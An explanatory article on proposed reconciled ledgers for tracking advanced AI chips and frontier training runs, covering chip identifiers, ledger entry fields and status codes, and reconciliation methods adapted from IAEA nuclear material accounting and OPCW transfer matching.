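# Reconciled inventory ledgers for advanced AI chips and frontier training runs

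## What is a reconciled ledger, and why propose one for AI chips?

A reconciled inventory ledger for AI chips would record which advanced chips exist, who holds them, where they are and which large training runs use them. Its distinguishing feature is that an authority routinely checks the seller's records against the buyer's, and both against a count of the chips themselves. Nobody keeps such a ledger today. Researchers have proposed parts of one to enforce export controls, to oversee AI companies at home and to verify international agreements. These three uses require rather different counts.

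### Chips, data centres and training runs

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for drawing images. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, distinguishes AI chips from gaming cards by the speed of their links to other chips. Those links matter because the hundreds or thousands of chips training one large model must constantly exchange results. Operators keep the chips in data centres, buildings with the power, cooling and cabling they need.

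A training run is the computation that produces a model. Over weeks or months, software repeatedly passes data through the model, measures the errors and adjusts the model's numerical weights. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. A frontier training run is one large enough to produce a model near the limit of current capability.

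Dividing a training run's total FLOP by the FLOP one chip can perform in a given period gives the number of chips needed to finish in that period. Shavit gives an H100's speed as 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day. Training OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 took roughly 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so ten H100s running constantly at full speed could repeat the work in a year. Real clusters run slower than that, so a chip count calculated this way is a minimum.

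### From a list to a ledger

A list of chips is one party's own record, such as a cloud company's stock sheet. A register also requires owners to file an entry and update it when something changes, as car owners do. A reconciled ledger needs at least two independent reports of the same chips and someone whose job is to compare them.

Suppose a seller reports shipping 1,000 chips and the buyer reports receiving 960. Neither the seller's list nor a register of owners would reveal the discrepancy on its own, because each contains only one of these figures. A reconciled ledger contains both, so it shows that 40 chips left the seller's books but never entered the buyer's.

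The buyer is a custodian, a company that physically holds chips and reports on them to a central authority, which compares the reports it receives. The chips a custodian holds on a given day are a stock, and the shipment is a flow. A custodian's old stock, plus what came in and minus what went out, should equal its new stock. Reconciliation is the work of finding out what happened to the 40 chips. They may be in a crate at the airport, at a second delivery address, or on their way back to the factory as faulty. Somebody may also have diverted them, which means moving them from their declared place, holder or use to an undeclared one.

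The buyer's report can be incomplete or incorrect. If the buyer received 1,000 chips and left out 40, every line is correct but the report is incomplete. If it received 960 and later sold ten without updating the report, the report lists every chip it still holds, but ten lines are false. An inspector can test correctness by picking a line and asking to see the chip. Completeness is harder to test because a missing chip has no line to start from, but comparing the report with the seller's figure can reveal the gap.

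Comparing the seller's and buyer's records won't reveal a sale that both leave out, because their books will still agree. Checking more sources helps. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that inspectors compare registry entries with factory output logs, customs and shipping documents, and purchase and deployment data from large users. Two colluding companies might control some of those records but would have trouble controlling all of them.

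### Why chips might be countable

The first reason to count hardware is that chips are easier to count than data, algorithms or trained models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can easily copy and share all three, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time. A regulator can also state a chip's computing power as a number.

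Few companies make these chips. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide, as of 2023, that could make chips at the 14-nanometre scale or finer, which efficient training chips require. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still relies on that figure. It needs updating, but production would still be concentrated even if the number had grown a fair amount. Shavit notes that the plants that cut and package finished wafers are more scattered, and therefore wants verified transport between each step.

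The high price of advanced AI chips limits who buys them. Avital Balwit, writing in the magazine Asterisk in 2023, put the A100 and H100 at $10,000 to $40,000 each and said manufacturers already mark such chips with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove. Most buyers run data centres, and such companies keep asset records anyway.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. An authority tracking frontier runs can therefore lose track of a few chips without losing track of a run. The same paper notes that a handful of GPUs can run the finished model, so a chip ledger is much better suited to monitoring how models are trained than how they are used.

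Counting chips is still hard. They are small enough to mail, and hundreds of thousands had already left the factory when Shavit wrote. Many of those lacked the security features that the proposal needs, and some were impossible for any government to locate. Barnett judges that tracking new production would be considerably easier than finding chips already sold.

### How the proposal developed

Cullen O'Keefe proposed an early version in the forum post *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*. He wanted "stock and flow accounting" of computing power. Holders would declare in real time which uniquely numbered chips they possessed, and undeclared transfers would carry penalties. O'Keefe wrote the post mainly to ask for precedents. He listed fissile material, firearms, cars, real estate and some financial instruments, and readers added aircraft, ship hulls and the controlled drugs that pharmacies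 must log. He admitted that many of the examples lacked some of the traits he wanted, which included being a physical object, having both civilian and military uses, and carrying a duty to register transfers as well as ownership.

In March 2023, Shavit proposed a "chip-owner directory" so that inspectors would know which chips a developer owns. Inspectors would check a random sample of those chips for traces of forbidden training, but the sample would mean little if the developer had more chips in an undisclosed warehouse. The directory would record each chip's chain of custody from the wafer to its final owner, and if chips or their precursors went missing along the way, the most recent holder would be responsible. Inspections would also test the directory, by showing whether each sampled chip is where the directory lists it.

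Seven months later, Fist and Grunewald proposed a central chip registry for a different reason. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), they were concerned that the US export-control office had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. Under their proposal, owners would report resale, loss and destruction to the registry, and there would also be random inspections. They thought a pilot might cost under $1 million.

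Balwit's article proposed linking a chip registry to training runs. Anyone with a large number of chips would "preregister" a run, stating what they planned to train and how they would test it. The AI company or the data centre hosting the run could file this, or both could, "to provide an additional check". If both filed, their records of how the chips were to be used could be compared, just as the two sides' records of a chip sale would be.

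Sastry and colleagues described an international version of the idea in 2024. Producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger, and auditors would search it for diversion and decide who was liable. This was one of many options they listed, and they differed widely on which were desirable. They also asked what a corrupt or oppressive government might do with the information, and whether small buyers could stay out of the ledger. *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, built on Shavit's directory and would have set up a separate body to do the tracking.

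In 2025 the registry became part of draft treaties. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes it the first phase of a "Secure Chips Agreement" and suggests that reports from six companies would be enough to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds a census of existing chips. The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes the chip registry in the articles of a model treaty. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the most advanced AI development.

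Several of these works rate the idea as practical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a registry of chip owners and locations "high" feasibility within a year, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls registry systems a near-term measure. These are judgements about setting up a registry, and nobody has yet had to reconcile one when reporting was deceptive or careless.

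### What each purpose would have to count

Return to the 40 missing chips, and suppose they are H100s. How much they matter depends on what the ledger is for.

A ledger for export control would cover chips that crossed a border, so that the authority can check whether each is still with its declared holder. CNAS estimated about a million exported controlled chips in 2023. The ledger could leave out chips that never left the United States, and it could largely ignore what anyone computes with the chips it covers. The working paper's goal was to hold smuggling into China to tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what one AI laboratory needs, and its inspections were designed to detect losses of 10,000 or more. Forty missing chips would give investigators a lead but little cause for alarm. It is hard to tell how far actual smuggling is from that target. CNAS (2025) later estimated that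 smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of China's training capacity, with a median of 10 percent. The width of that range is a fair argument for better records.

Domestic oversight shifts attention from where chips are to how they are used. Most AI development runs on rented chips, as Sastry and colleagues note, so an entry recording that a cloud company owns 50,000 of them doesn't show which customer trained what. The ledger would need to include chip-hours (one chip in use for one hour), the customer's identity and a declaration for each large run, but it could leave out small owners. Gaining or losing 40 chips hardly changes what a laboratory with tens of thousands can build. A large undeclared run would be far more serious, even if every chip were present and recorded.

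An international agreement needs the longest list. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state would have 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. It would then have to update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chip. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. The 40 missing chips, if connected, would form an illegal cluster two and a half times the permitted size. At Shavit's figure for the H100's speed, they could reach the draft's absolute limit on training, 10²⁴ FLOP, in just under ten months of continuous use.

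The requirements are strict because Scher and colleagues argue that the risk lies in the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so old stock matters even if new chips soon vastly outnumber it. They also expect Washington and Beijing each to assume that the other is hiding some chips, so voluntary declarations would satisfy neither. The ledger would have to cover military data centres too, and Barnett doubts that states would agree to that.

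Such a treaty would also need records of how chips are used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes compute accounting, in which a verifier estimates how much computing a party has done and checks that the work the party declared explains a high fraction of it.

### The objection from better algorithms

Counting chips is useful only as long as the count indicates what their owner can build, and that link is weakening because programmers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold saving each year, and they note that the size of cluster an authority must watch shrinks by the same factor. Barnett collects other researchers' estimates, which range from 3 to 60 times a year.

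A ledger's usefulness depends on where in that range the true rate falls. If a capability needs 10,000 chips today, a threefold annual saving would reduce that to about 370 after three years, which is still a conspicuous purchase. A sixtyfold saving would reduce it to fewer than 200 after one year and about three after two, and no ledger would help. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the model design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold by itself. Faster chips are easier to account for than better algorithms, because an authority can count chips in H100-equivalents but has no comparable unit for algorithmic improvements.

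Some critics doubt that large training runs are the main source of danger. A commenter on *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* called the plan solid if most of the risk comes from big data centres, but did not believe that it does. The author replied that individuals would probably not train dangerously misaligned models before large companies did.

That reply resembles Shavit's. The runs that society most needs to know about may be those near the frontier, and a frontier developer tends to use any compute it saves to train a stronger model rather than to shrink its cluster. The limited evidence mostly supports this. In 2023 CNAS wrote that a frontier model took thousands or even tens of thousands of chips, and Barnett's figure for 2026 is 10,000 or 100,000. Clusters did not shrink over that period, even though algorithms improved. Both sources give round numbers in passing,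 though, and neither presents them as measurements.

By contrast, DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues place it near the state of the art as of August 2025. By Shavit's arithmetic, about 1,200 H100s could do that much computation in a month at full speed, or about 2,400 at half speed. A developer willing to be slightly behind the leaders could evidently manage with far fewer chips than they use.

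The objection is therefore more serious for some of the three purposes than for others. The reply to it is strong for an export-control office that wants to stop a rival from keeping pace, because the frontier keeps moving. Much the same is true for a domestic regulator if its rules apply to the largest models of the day. The reply does little for a treaty meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, because the number of chips needed to reach that level falls every year, however large frontier runs are. Scher and colleagues accept this. Their draft also restricts research into better algorithms, and they argue that without such limits ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough.

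## What would the ledger record about each chip?

A seller and a buyer can compare their counts only if both count the same thing, but "one chip" means different things at different points in the supply chain.

### What counts as one chip

A factory makes many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer, which workers cut into pieces called dies. A packaging plant seals one or more dies into a packaged chip, often alongside memory. An assembler mounts the chips on boards and puts the boards into servers, which a data centre stacks in racks. Each company tends to count the units it handles.

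Suppose a chip designer ships 1,000 packaged chips, each with two dies inside, and the assembler puts eight in each server. The factory records 2,000 dies, the designer records 1,000 chips and the cloud company records 125 servers. All three figures are correct, and a central authority can convert between them if it knows what each package and server contains. The conversion can give the wrong count once someone changes the contents. If the cloud company removes one chip from each of 40 servers, it still has 125 servers, but they now hold 960 chips, and an authority that multiplies by eight will still count 1,000.

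Serial numbers can also be ambiguous, since Nvidia warns in the manual for nvidia-smi, its GPU management program, that several GPUs on one board may share the board's serial number. Each GPU also has its own UUID (universally unique identifier), which the program can list. Two custodians with identical stock could therefore report different totals if one counts board serial numbers and the other counts UUIDs.

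The packaged chip seems the best unit to track, because it normally stays in one piece until someone destroys it, while boards and servers gain and lose parts. Its entry can list the dies inside it and the board and server that currently hold it. When a technician moves the chip, only the board and server details change.

### How an inspector would identify a chip

The easiest identifier to read is the printed serial number. Every GPU carries a label with the number and a bar code, according to Nvidia's *How to Locate the Serial Number of an NVIDIA GPU* (2023). An inspector with a scanner could quickly scan a room of accessible cards, but anyone can peel a label off one card and put it on another. Administrators can also read the number through nvidia-smi or the baseboard management controller, a small processor for managing a server remotely. Reading it by software avoids the label but relies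 on a machine that the custodian controls.

The electronic chip identifier, or ECID, is part of the die. According to Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made*, the factory writes it during wafer testing, before packaging, by blowing a pattern of one-time fuses in each die. The pattern typically encodes the production lot, the wafer number and the die's coordinates on the wafer. An inspector reads it by connecting a standard adapter to four or five test pins on the circuit board, without opening the package. The code shows where the die came from but not who owns it now.

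Altering an ECID is much harder than swapping a label. An attacker could corrupt the code by blowing more fuses, but can't restore a blown fuse. To write in another chip's number, they would have to strip the package from the die, rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam and reseal the package. Laboratories can examine a package for signs of such work. Cankaya thinks they could also detect traces of the acids used to remove packaging, but he found no published demonstration of this as a test for tampering. His account of the pins comes from the general industry standard, so someone would still have to confirm that inspectors can read the code on each model of AI chip.

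Cankaya also argues that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, already has a record of every one it made. He infers this without citing any TSMC document, and his title says "most definitely" while his text says "in all likelihood". He documents the relevant standard, IEEE 1149.1-2013, but doesn't show that TSMC follows it. The inference is still reasonable, because a factory needs some such numbering to trace faults to a wafer. He wants TSMC to publish a cryptographic commitment to these records so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. Even perfect factory records would only show which dies exist, so the ledger would need other reports to show who has them.

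A cryptographic device key lets the authority identify a chip from a distance. The chip contains a private key, and the ledger holds the matching public key. The authority sends a fresh random number, the chip signs it, and the authority checks the signature with the public key. A correct signature proves that whatever answered has the private key. If someone extracts that key, another machine can give the same answer. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats protecting the key as the main security issue in remote location checks.

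Shavit wants chips to resist side-channel attacks, which recover keys from physical traces such as power use. He reported in 2023 that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to adopt Caliptra, an open design for a chip's security core. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would allow the cryptographic identifier to be in either hardware or firmware, the low-level software a chip loads when it starts. The firmware version is presumably weaker unless the chip refuses firmware that its maker hasn't signed.

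In 2024, Sastry and colleagues still considered how to add a unique identifier cheaply without harming the chip an open question. One idea they mentioned was a physically unclonable function, which derives a fingerprint from a device's physical irregularities. If ECIDs are as common as Cankaya believes, the industry has largely solved the problem of numbering chips. It is much harder to keep a chip's cryptographic key secret from a well-funded owner who can examine the chip in a laboratory.

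### What an entry would contain

Published proposals specify the contents only loosely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists serial numbers, ownership history, declared use, location and transfers. A narrower version comes from Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Huizenga, a member of the US House of Representatives, would allow the Secretary of Commerce to keep a record of exported chips with the location and current end-user of each. The Secretary could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting them. A ledger that an authority can reconcile needs rather more, including dates and evidence:

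| Field | What it would hold |
|---|---|
| Identifier | ECID of each die, public key if the chip has one, current board serial number |
| Model | The manufacturer's product name, such as H100 |
| Computing power | Total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure |
| Owner | The company with legal title |
| Custodian | The company that physically holds the chip |
| Operator | The company that controls what runs on it, with any long-term customer |
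| Site | Address, building and, ideally, rack |
| Status | Where the chip is in its life, such as in storage or installed |
| Date | When a change happened and when the authority heard of it |
| Evidence | Delivery note, scan, signed reply from the chip or inspection report |

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Shavit puts an H100's speed at 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000 with 16-bit numbers. Recording TPP lets the authority add up holdings of different chip models.

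A chip's owner, custodian and user may be three separate parties. A finance company might own 5,000 chips and lease them to a cloud company, which keeps them in its data centre and rents their computing power to an AI developer on another continent. The finance company may never see the chips, and the developer may not know which building they are in. If all three reported the chips as their own, the authority would count 15,000.

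Who uses a chip can matter even when its owner and location stay the same. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) reports that, under a US Commerce Department rule effective 19 November 2026, a foreign data centre that already holds controlled chips may need a licence before it uses them to provide large amounts of computing to a customer headquartered in China. A ledger entry with only an owner and an address would not show this use. But most customers come and go too quickly to list against individual chips, so their use belongs in separate records of computing jobs.

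### Status codes

Eight statuses would cover most of a chip's life. A chip is *made* once the packaging plant has finished and tested it. It is *in transit* from when one custodian sends it until the next confirms receipt. The sender would stay responsible until the receiver signs, under Shavit's rule that the most recent holder answers for anything missing. A chip on a shelf or in an unused server is *in storage*, and one that an operator can use is *installed*.

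*Under repair* means that a named repairer has the chip. *Lost* means that the custodian has searched for it without success. The entry for a lost chip should stay open because someone else may be using the chip. *Destroyed* is the only final status and should require a witness. Until someone witnesses its destruction, a broken chip would stay listed as in storage or under repair. If one owner reported many chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition, Shavit would have the authority investigate whether the owner was lying.

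*Resold* is an awkward status because a sale is an event, and the ledger must still record where the chip is afterwards. It works best as a code that closes the seller's entry and opens the buyer's. The chip's next status is then in transit or in storage, or still installed if the buyer takes over the whole site.

### The life of one chip

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a registry that follows each chip from fabrication to deployment to destruction. For a single chip that fails once and has two owners after leaving the assembler, the entries might run as follows:

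| Event | Who reports it | What changes in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Factory tests the wafer | Factory | New die record with an ECID |
| Packaging plant finishes the chip | Packaging plant | New chip entry with model, TPP and a link to the die; *made* |
| Plant ships the chip | Packaging plant | *In transit* |
| Assembler receives it and builds it into a server | Assembler | New custodian, board number and server number; *in storage* |
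| Assembler sells and ships the server | Assembler and cloud company | New owner; *in transit* |
| Cloud company starts using the server | Cloud company | New custodian, operator and site; *installed* |
| Chip fails and goes to a repair shop | Cloud company and repair shop | New custodian and site; *under repair* |
| Repair shop returns it on a new board | Repair shop and cloud company | New board number, same ECID; *installed* |
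| Cloud company sells it | Cloud company and second owner | *Resold*, then a new owner, operator and site; *installed* |
| Second owner sends it for scrap | Second owner and recycler | New custodian; *in storage* |
| Recycler shreds it | Recycler and inspector | Certificate as evidence; *destroyed* |

It is easy to lose track of a chip during repair. A shop may keep the faulty chip and send back a different working one, so the cloud company's total stays the same but the identity of one of its chips changes. If the shop can fix the old chip, it can sell it. A dishonest custodian could also declare good chips faulty and send them to a complicit repair shop. Repair shops therefore have to report as custodians too. Huizenga's amendment addresses a similar risk. It would accept periodic statements from trusted companies that all their chips are present, but only if those companies also keep secure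 control of repair and disposal.

A chip's second sale is the transaction an authority is least likely to learn about if both parties are abroad. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, a study of a US registration scheme by the research group Convergence Analysis, found precedents for requiring American organisations to report transfers of sensitive goods. It found no precedent for enforcing such a requirement on transfers between two foreign organisations. The US government could threaten to cut off companies that refused to report, but the group expected allies to object.

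Before a chip is shredded, the inspector has to read its ECID, because nobody can read it afterward. The inspector then has to watch that same chip go into the shredder. If the certificate recorded only the weight of scrap, an owner could destroy cheap boards and keep the expensive ones.

### Which chips and holdings to include

Tracking every processor in the world through these steps would be impractical, so a ledger needs a threshold for inclusion. The threshold can apply to the individual chip, the size of a holding, or both.

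US export bills set thresholds for individual chips, although legislators did not write them for a full ledger. Congress Docket's *License requirement for exports of covered integrated circuits to countries of concern* summarises a bill that covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, about three-tenths of an H100's. The threshold falls to 2,400 for chips with a performance density of at least 1.6, and to 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. Without this second measure, a designer could split a powerful chip into several small ones that each fell below the limit. Separate limits apply to how fast a chip exchanges data with memory and with other chips. Officials could later update the figures, and would have to as chips improve.

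Gaming cards are the hard case. The Senate Banking Committee's text of the GAIN AI bill excludes chips "not designed or marketed for data centers", and the AI Overwatch bill, as published by Punchbowl News, has nearly the same exclusion. An earlier draft on the House Rules Committee's website defined coverage by export-control class and only let the Secretary narrow it to data-centre products, whereas Huizenga's version makes the exclusion part of the definition. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders have since agreed to put the Chip Security Act, which is on the same subject, into the final defence package with minimal changes.

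Leaving gaming cards out makes practical sense, because private individuals buy them and their slower links to other chips make them poorly suited to large clusters. They are also awkward to register. In the forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers*, a user who looked through results posted online found that Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards always reported their serial number to software as "N/A". The user also doubted that the several companies making these boards coordinate their numbering. This was one person's informal search, but it suggests that a gaming-card register couldn't rely on serial numbers.

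The exclusion is weak because it depends on how a company designs and advertises a card. A gaming card could exceed 4,800 TPP and still be exempt, even if it were one of a thousand in a warehouse. A sensible compromise would be to ignore single cards and require sellers to report bulk orders.

Exempting small holdings raises a similar problem. Shavit would exempt individual buyers of data-centre chips if they account for a small fraction of the total. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 16 H100s, so 1,000 owners could each keep 15 without declaring them, or 15,000 in all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that distributed training, in which chips at many sites work on one model, may require a verifier to monitor even fairly small data centres.

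*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that spreading a run over many sites wastes computing power, so the developer needs more chips in total, which are hard to assemble unnoticed if a registry covers a large share of the world's stock. By that reasoning, small exemptions are tolerable as long as the total of exempt chips stays small. The authority can know that total only if someone reports the exempt chips at least once.

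That first report need not burden small owners. Convergence Analysis estimated that registering chips at manufacture would need only two or three American vendors to cooperate, because Nvidia and AMD had over 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips. Most other designers kept their chips and sold access to them through the cloud. A ledger that starts with the first sale would miss those chips because they are never sold. This is a good reason to include large cloud companies among the first to report, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* does.

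Barnett would reduce the number of small owners by limiting direct sales to them and steering them towards the cloud. The chips would then stay in a few large data centres that are easy to track, but universities and small companies would depend on a few cloud providers. Registering every data-centre chip at the factory and having the vendor report its first buyer would achieve much of the same coverage with less burden on them. Large custodians would then file regular stock reports, while small ones would report only when they sold, lost or scrapped a chip.

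## How are reported stocks reconciled?

A large custodian's stock report is of little use unless the central authority can calculate beforehand what the report should show. Nuclear safeguards, the checks that keep countries from turning civilian uranium and plutonium into weapons, have long used a simple sum to do this.

### The nuclear method

Each state that has a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must keep its own accounting system and report from it, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008). Staff at a reactor or fuel plant write the records. A state authority collects their reports and sends them to the IAEA, whose inspectors verify them. The authority should be independent of the plants and of anyone promoting nuclear energy. A chip treaty would probably need the same three levels. For export control or domestic oversight,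 custodians could report directly to a national authority.

The accounts are kept for bounded spaces that the IAEA calls material balance areas. It draws each boundary so that staff can measure everything that crosses it and everything inside. Most facilities are a single area. Large, complicated plants may have several, and several small holders can share one. Staff report material that crosses the boundary but not material that moves around inside.

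The natural accounting area for chips is the data centre. A technician could then move a server between racks without filing a transfer, but would have to file one before sending it to another site. A company with six data centres might prefer to treat them all as one area to save paperwork, but if chips went missing, the accounts would not show which site had lost them.

States send the IAEA four main reports, and each has an obvious chip equivalent:

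| IAEA report | What it contains | Deadline | Chip equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial report | All material under safeguards at the start | 30 days after the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect | The opening balance |
| Inventory change report | Receipts, shipments, losses and other changes | 30 days after the end of the month of the change | Deliveries, sales and destruction |
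| Physical inventory listing | What staff found at a stocktaking, batch by batch | 30 days after the stocktaking | A scanned list of the chips on site |
| Material balance report | A comparison of the books with that listing | 30 days after the stocktaking | The same comparison for chips |

The comparison takes two steps. The book inventory is the stock that should be present according to the records, and the physical inventory is the stock that staff find:

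*Book inventory = previous physical inventory + increases − decreases*

*Material unaccounted for = book inventory − current physical inventory*

Material unaccounted for is the opening stock plus receipts, minus removals, minus the closing physical stock. It is positive when staff find less than the books show and negative when they find more. The IAEA treats a positive figure as an estimate of how much material might have been available to divert, not as proof of diversion.

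### Why chips should balance better than plutonium

The IAEA normally expects no difference between recorded and physical stocks at facilities that handle separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. It expects a nonzero difference at plants that handle material in bulk, because measurements are uncertain and the process affects the result.

Plutonium in a reprocessing plant flows through tanks and pipes as a solution. Operators estimate the amount from the volume and concentration of the liquid, and each measurement has an error. Some plutonium also sticks to the equipment or leaves with the waste. Suppose a plant processes 5,000 kilograms a year and can measure it to within 1 percent. Its books could be wrong by 50 kilograms even if nobody had stolen anything, and a bomb needs less than 10 kilograms. The error in kilograms grows with the amount processed, so a theft would be easier to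 hide at a larger plant.

Chips are counted in whole units, so their ledgers don't need the line for rounding that the IAEA's reports do. Without measurement error, a difference between the recorded stock and the physical count should come from a mistake in the records, a real loss, or diversion.

That expectation is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on a national stock of chips. A stocktaker can skip a rack, scan a label twice or count boards instead of chips. A careful recount removes these mistakes, whereas measuring the plutonium again would only produce another estimate with its own measurement error.

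### A worked balance

Suppose a cloud company starts the year with 120,000 chips. It receives 30,000, ships 8,000 to other custodians and destroys 1,500. At the end of the year its staff count what is there:

| Line | Chips |
|---|---:|
| Opening stock | 120,000 |
| Received | + 30,000 |
| Shipped | − 8,000 |
| Destroyed | − 1,500 |
| **Book inventory** | **140,500** |
| Physical inventory | − 139,900 |
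| **Missing** | **600** |
| In transit | − 450 |
| In repair | − 100 |
| **Unexplained difference** | **50** |

Of the 600 missing chips, 450 are in transit and stay on the company's books until a receiver signs for them. Another 100 are at a repair shop that has signed for them, but the company forgot to record the handover. The remaining 50 are unexplained.

The authority should also ask for evidence for the other 550. The 450 should match chips that named receivers are expecting, and the 100 should appear in the repair shop's own report. If only 430 of the 450 arrive, the unexplained difference rises from 50 to 70.

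Fifty chips are about 0.04 percent of the company's stock, a smaller error than plutonium plants usually achieve. The company can also list which 50 are missing, because each chip has its own identifier. Investigators can then look for those chips at repair shops, at resellers and in other custodians' reports.

Identifiers also expose errors that cancel out in the totals. Suppose 30 of the 139,900 chips that the staff counted are not on the company's books. Then 630 of the listed chips are missing, and 80 of those are unexplained. The 30 surplus chips also need an explanation, since another custodian may be looking for them. The authority should therefore compare the two lists chip by chip and never subtract a surplus from a shortage.

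Small losses can also go unnoticed because, under the IAEA's method, the closing physical inventory becomes the opening figure for the next period, so an unexplained difference isn't carried forward. A thief who took 50 chips before every quarterly stocktaking would have 1,000 after five years, but no single balance would show a gap of more than 50. A chip ledger can prevent this by keeping the entry for each missing chip open. The authority should also add up each custodian's unexplained differences over several years.

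Stocktaking needs a rule about timing. The IAEA treats any change on the day of the count as having happened before the count, and the next period begins at midnight. A chip authority that is careless about timing might let a company count a rack at one site on Monday, move it to another and count it again on Tuesday. Someone would have to compare the two sites' lists to notice that the same identifiers appear in both.

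### Matching the two sides of a transfer

Receipts and shipments are the easiest figures in the balance to check, because two parties report each of them. No authority has a procedure for matching these reports for chips yet, but most of the steps in a workable one could come from nuclear and chemical controls.

The sender would file a report on the day the chips leave, listing each chip's identifier, the receiver's name, the carrier and the expected arrival date. The ledger would then show the chips as in transit. When they arrived, the receiver would scan them and file its own list within, say, two days. The receiver should not see the sender's list first, because a busy clerk might approve it without checking.

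Under the IAEA's system, a plant that receives nuclear material first enters the sender's weight. If its own measurement differs, it then reports a "shipper/receiver difference", dated to the day it found the discrepancy. This suits nuclear material because two laboratories will rarely get the same weight for it. Chip ledgers don't need a provisional figure, but they would benefit from keeping the original number beside any correction.

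Software could then compare the two lists by identifier:

| Sender's report | Receiver's report | Likely meaning | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the chip | Lists the chip | The transfer is complete | Moves the chip to the receiver's books |
| Lists the chip | Nothing, and the chip is not yet due | The chip is still travelling | Waits |
| Lists the chip | Nothing, and the deadline has passed | Delay, late paperwork, loss or diversion | Queries both parties and the carrier |
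| Nothing | Lists the chip | The sender left it out, or it came from somewhere else | Traces the last recorded holder |
| Lists one identifier | Lists another | A typing error or a substituted chip | Asks for a fresh reading of the ECID |

The deadlines determine how much of a head start a diverter gets. Under the IAEA's limits, a shipment on 1 January need not appear in a report until early March. The 90-day updates in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could be slower, though the draft also requires notice before chips move. Two or three months is long enough to install stolen chips in another country and start using them. If instead the sender reported at once, the crate was due in ten days, and the receiver had two days to scan it, the authority could send a query about a missing crate on day 13.

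The query can follow a model from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention. When two governments' trade figures differ, the OPCW writes to them and they reply on a standard form. The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) tells them to choose a cause from a list, such as a drafting error or a shipment at the end of the year. Choosing certain causes counts as consent to amend the government's earlier declaration. Emails refer to each case by a code to avoid revealing the trading partner's name.

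A government that has checked its figures and found nothing wrong can choose "not identified" from the menu. If both governments choose it, the gap between their figures remains.

A chip authority could then ask the carrier and customs office for their documents, and after that have both companies recount and send fresh ECID readings. If the chips were still missing, it could send an inspector. If the inspector didn't find them, the authority would list the chips as lost and, under Shavit's rule, hold the last confirmed holder responsible. A custodian who discovers a theft should report it immediately, much as states must send the IAEA a special report in unusual circumstances.

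Companies will make honest mistakes and must be able to correct them. The IAEA has states put corrections in a later report and keeps a record of every change. Without such a record, a custodian queried about a discrepancy could hide it by editing the old entry.

### How well matching works for chemicals

The OPCW's figures show how often routine matching fails. Each year, member states declare how much of each controlled chemical they exported to and imported from every other country. The convention divides these chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 is the most tightly controlled, while industry trades Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in much larger amounts.

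In their declarations for 2023, member states reported 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals to one another, according to OPCW (2025). Of these, 807 exceeded the quantity that states must declare. The exporter's and importer's declarations disagreed for 567 of the 807, or 70 percent, and the disagreements involved 89 states.

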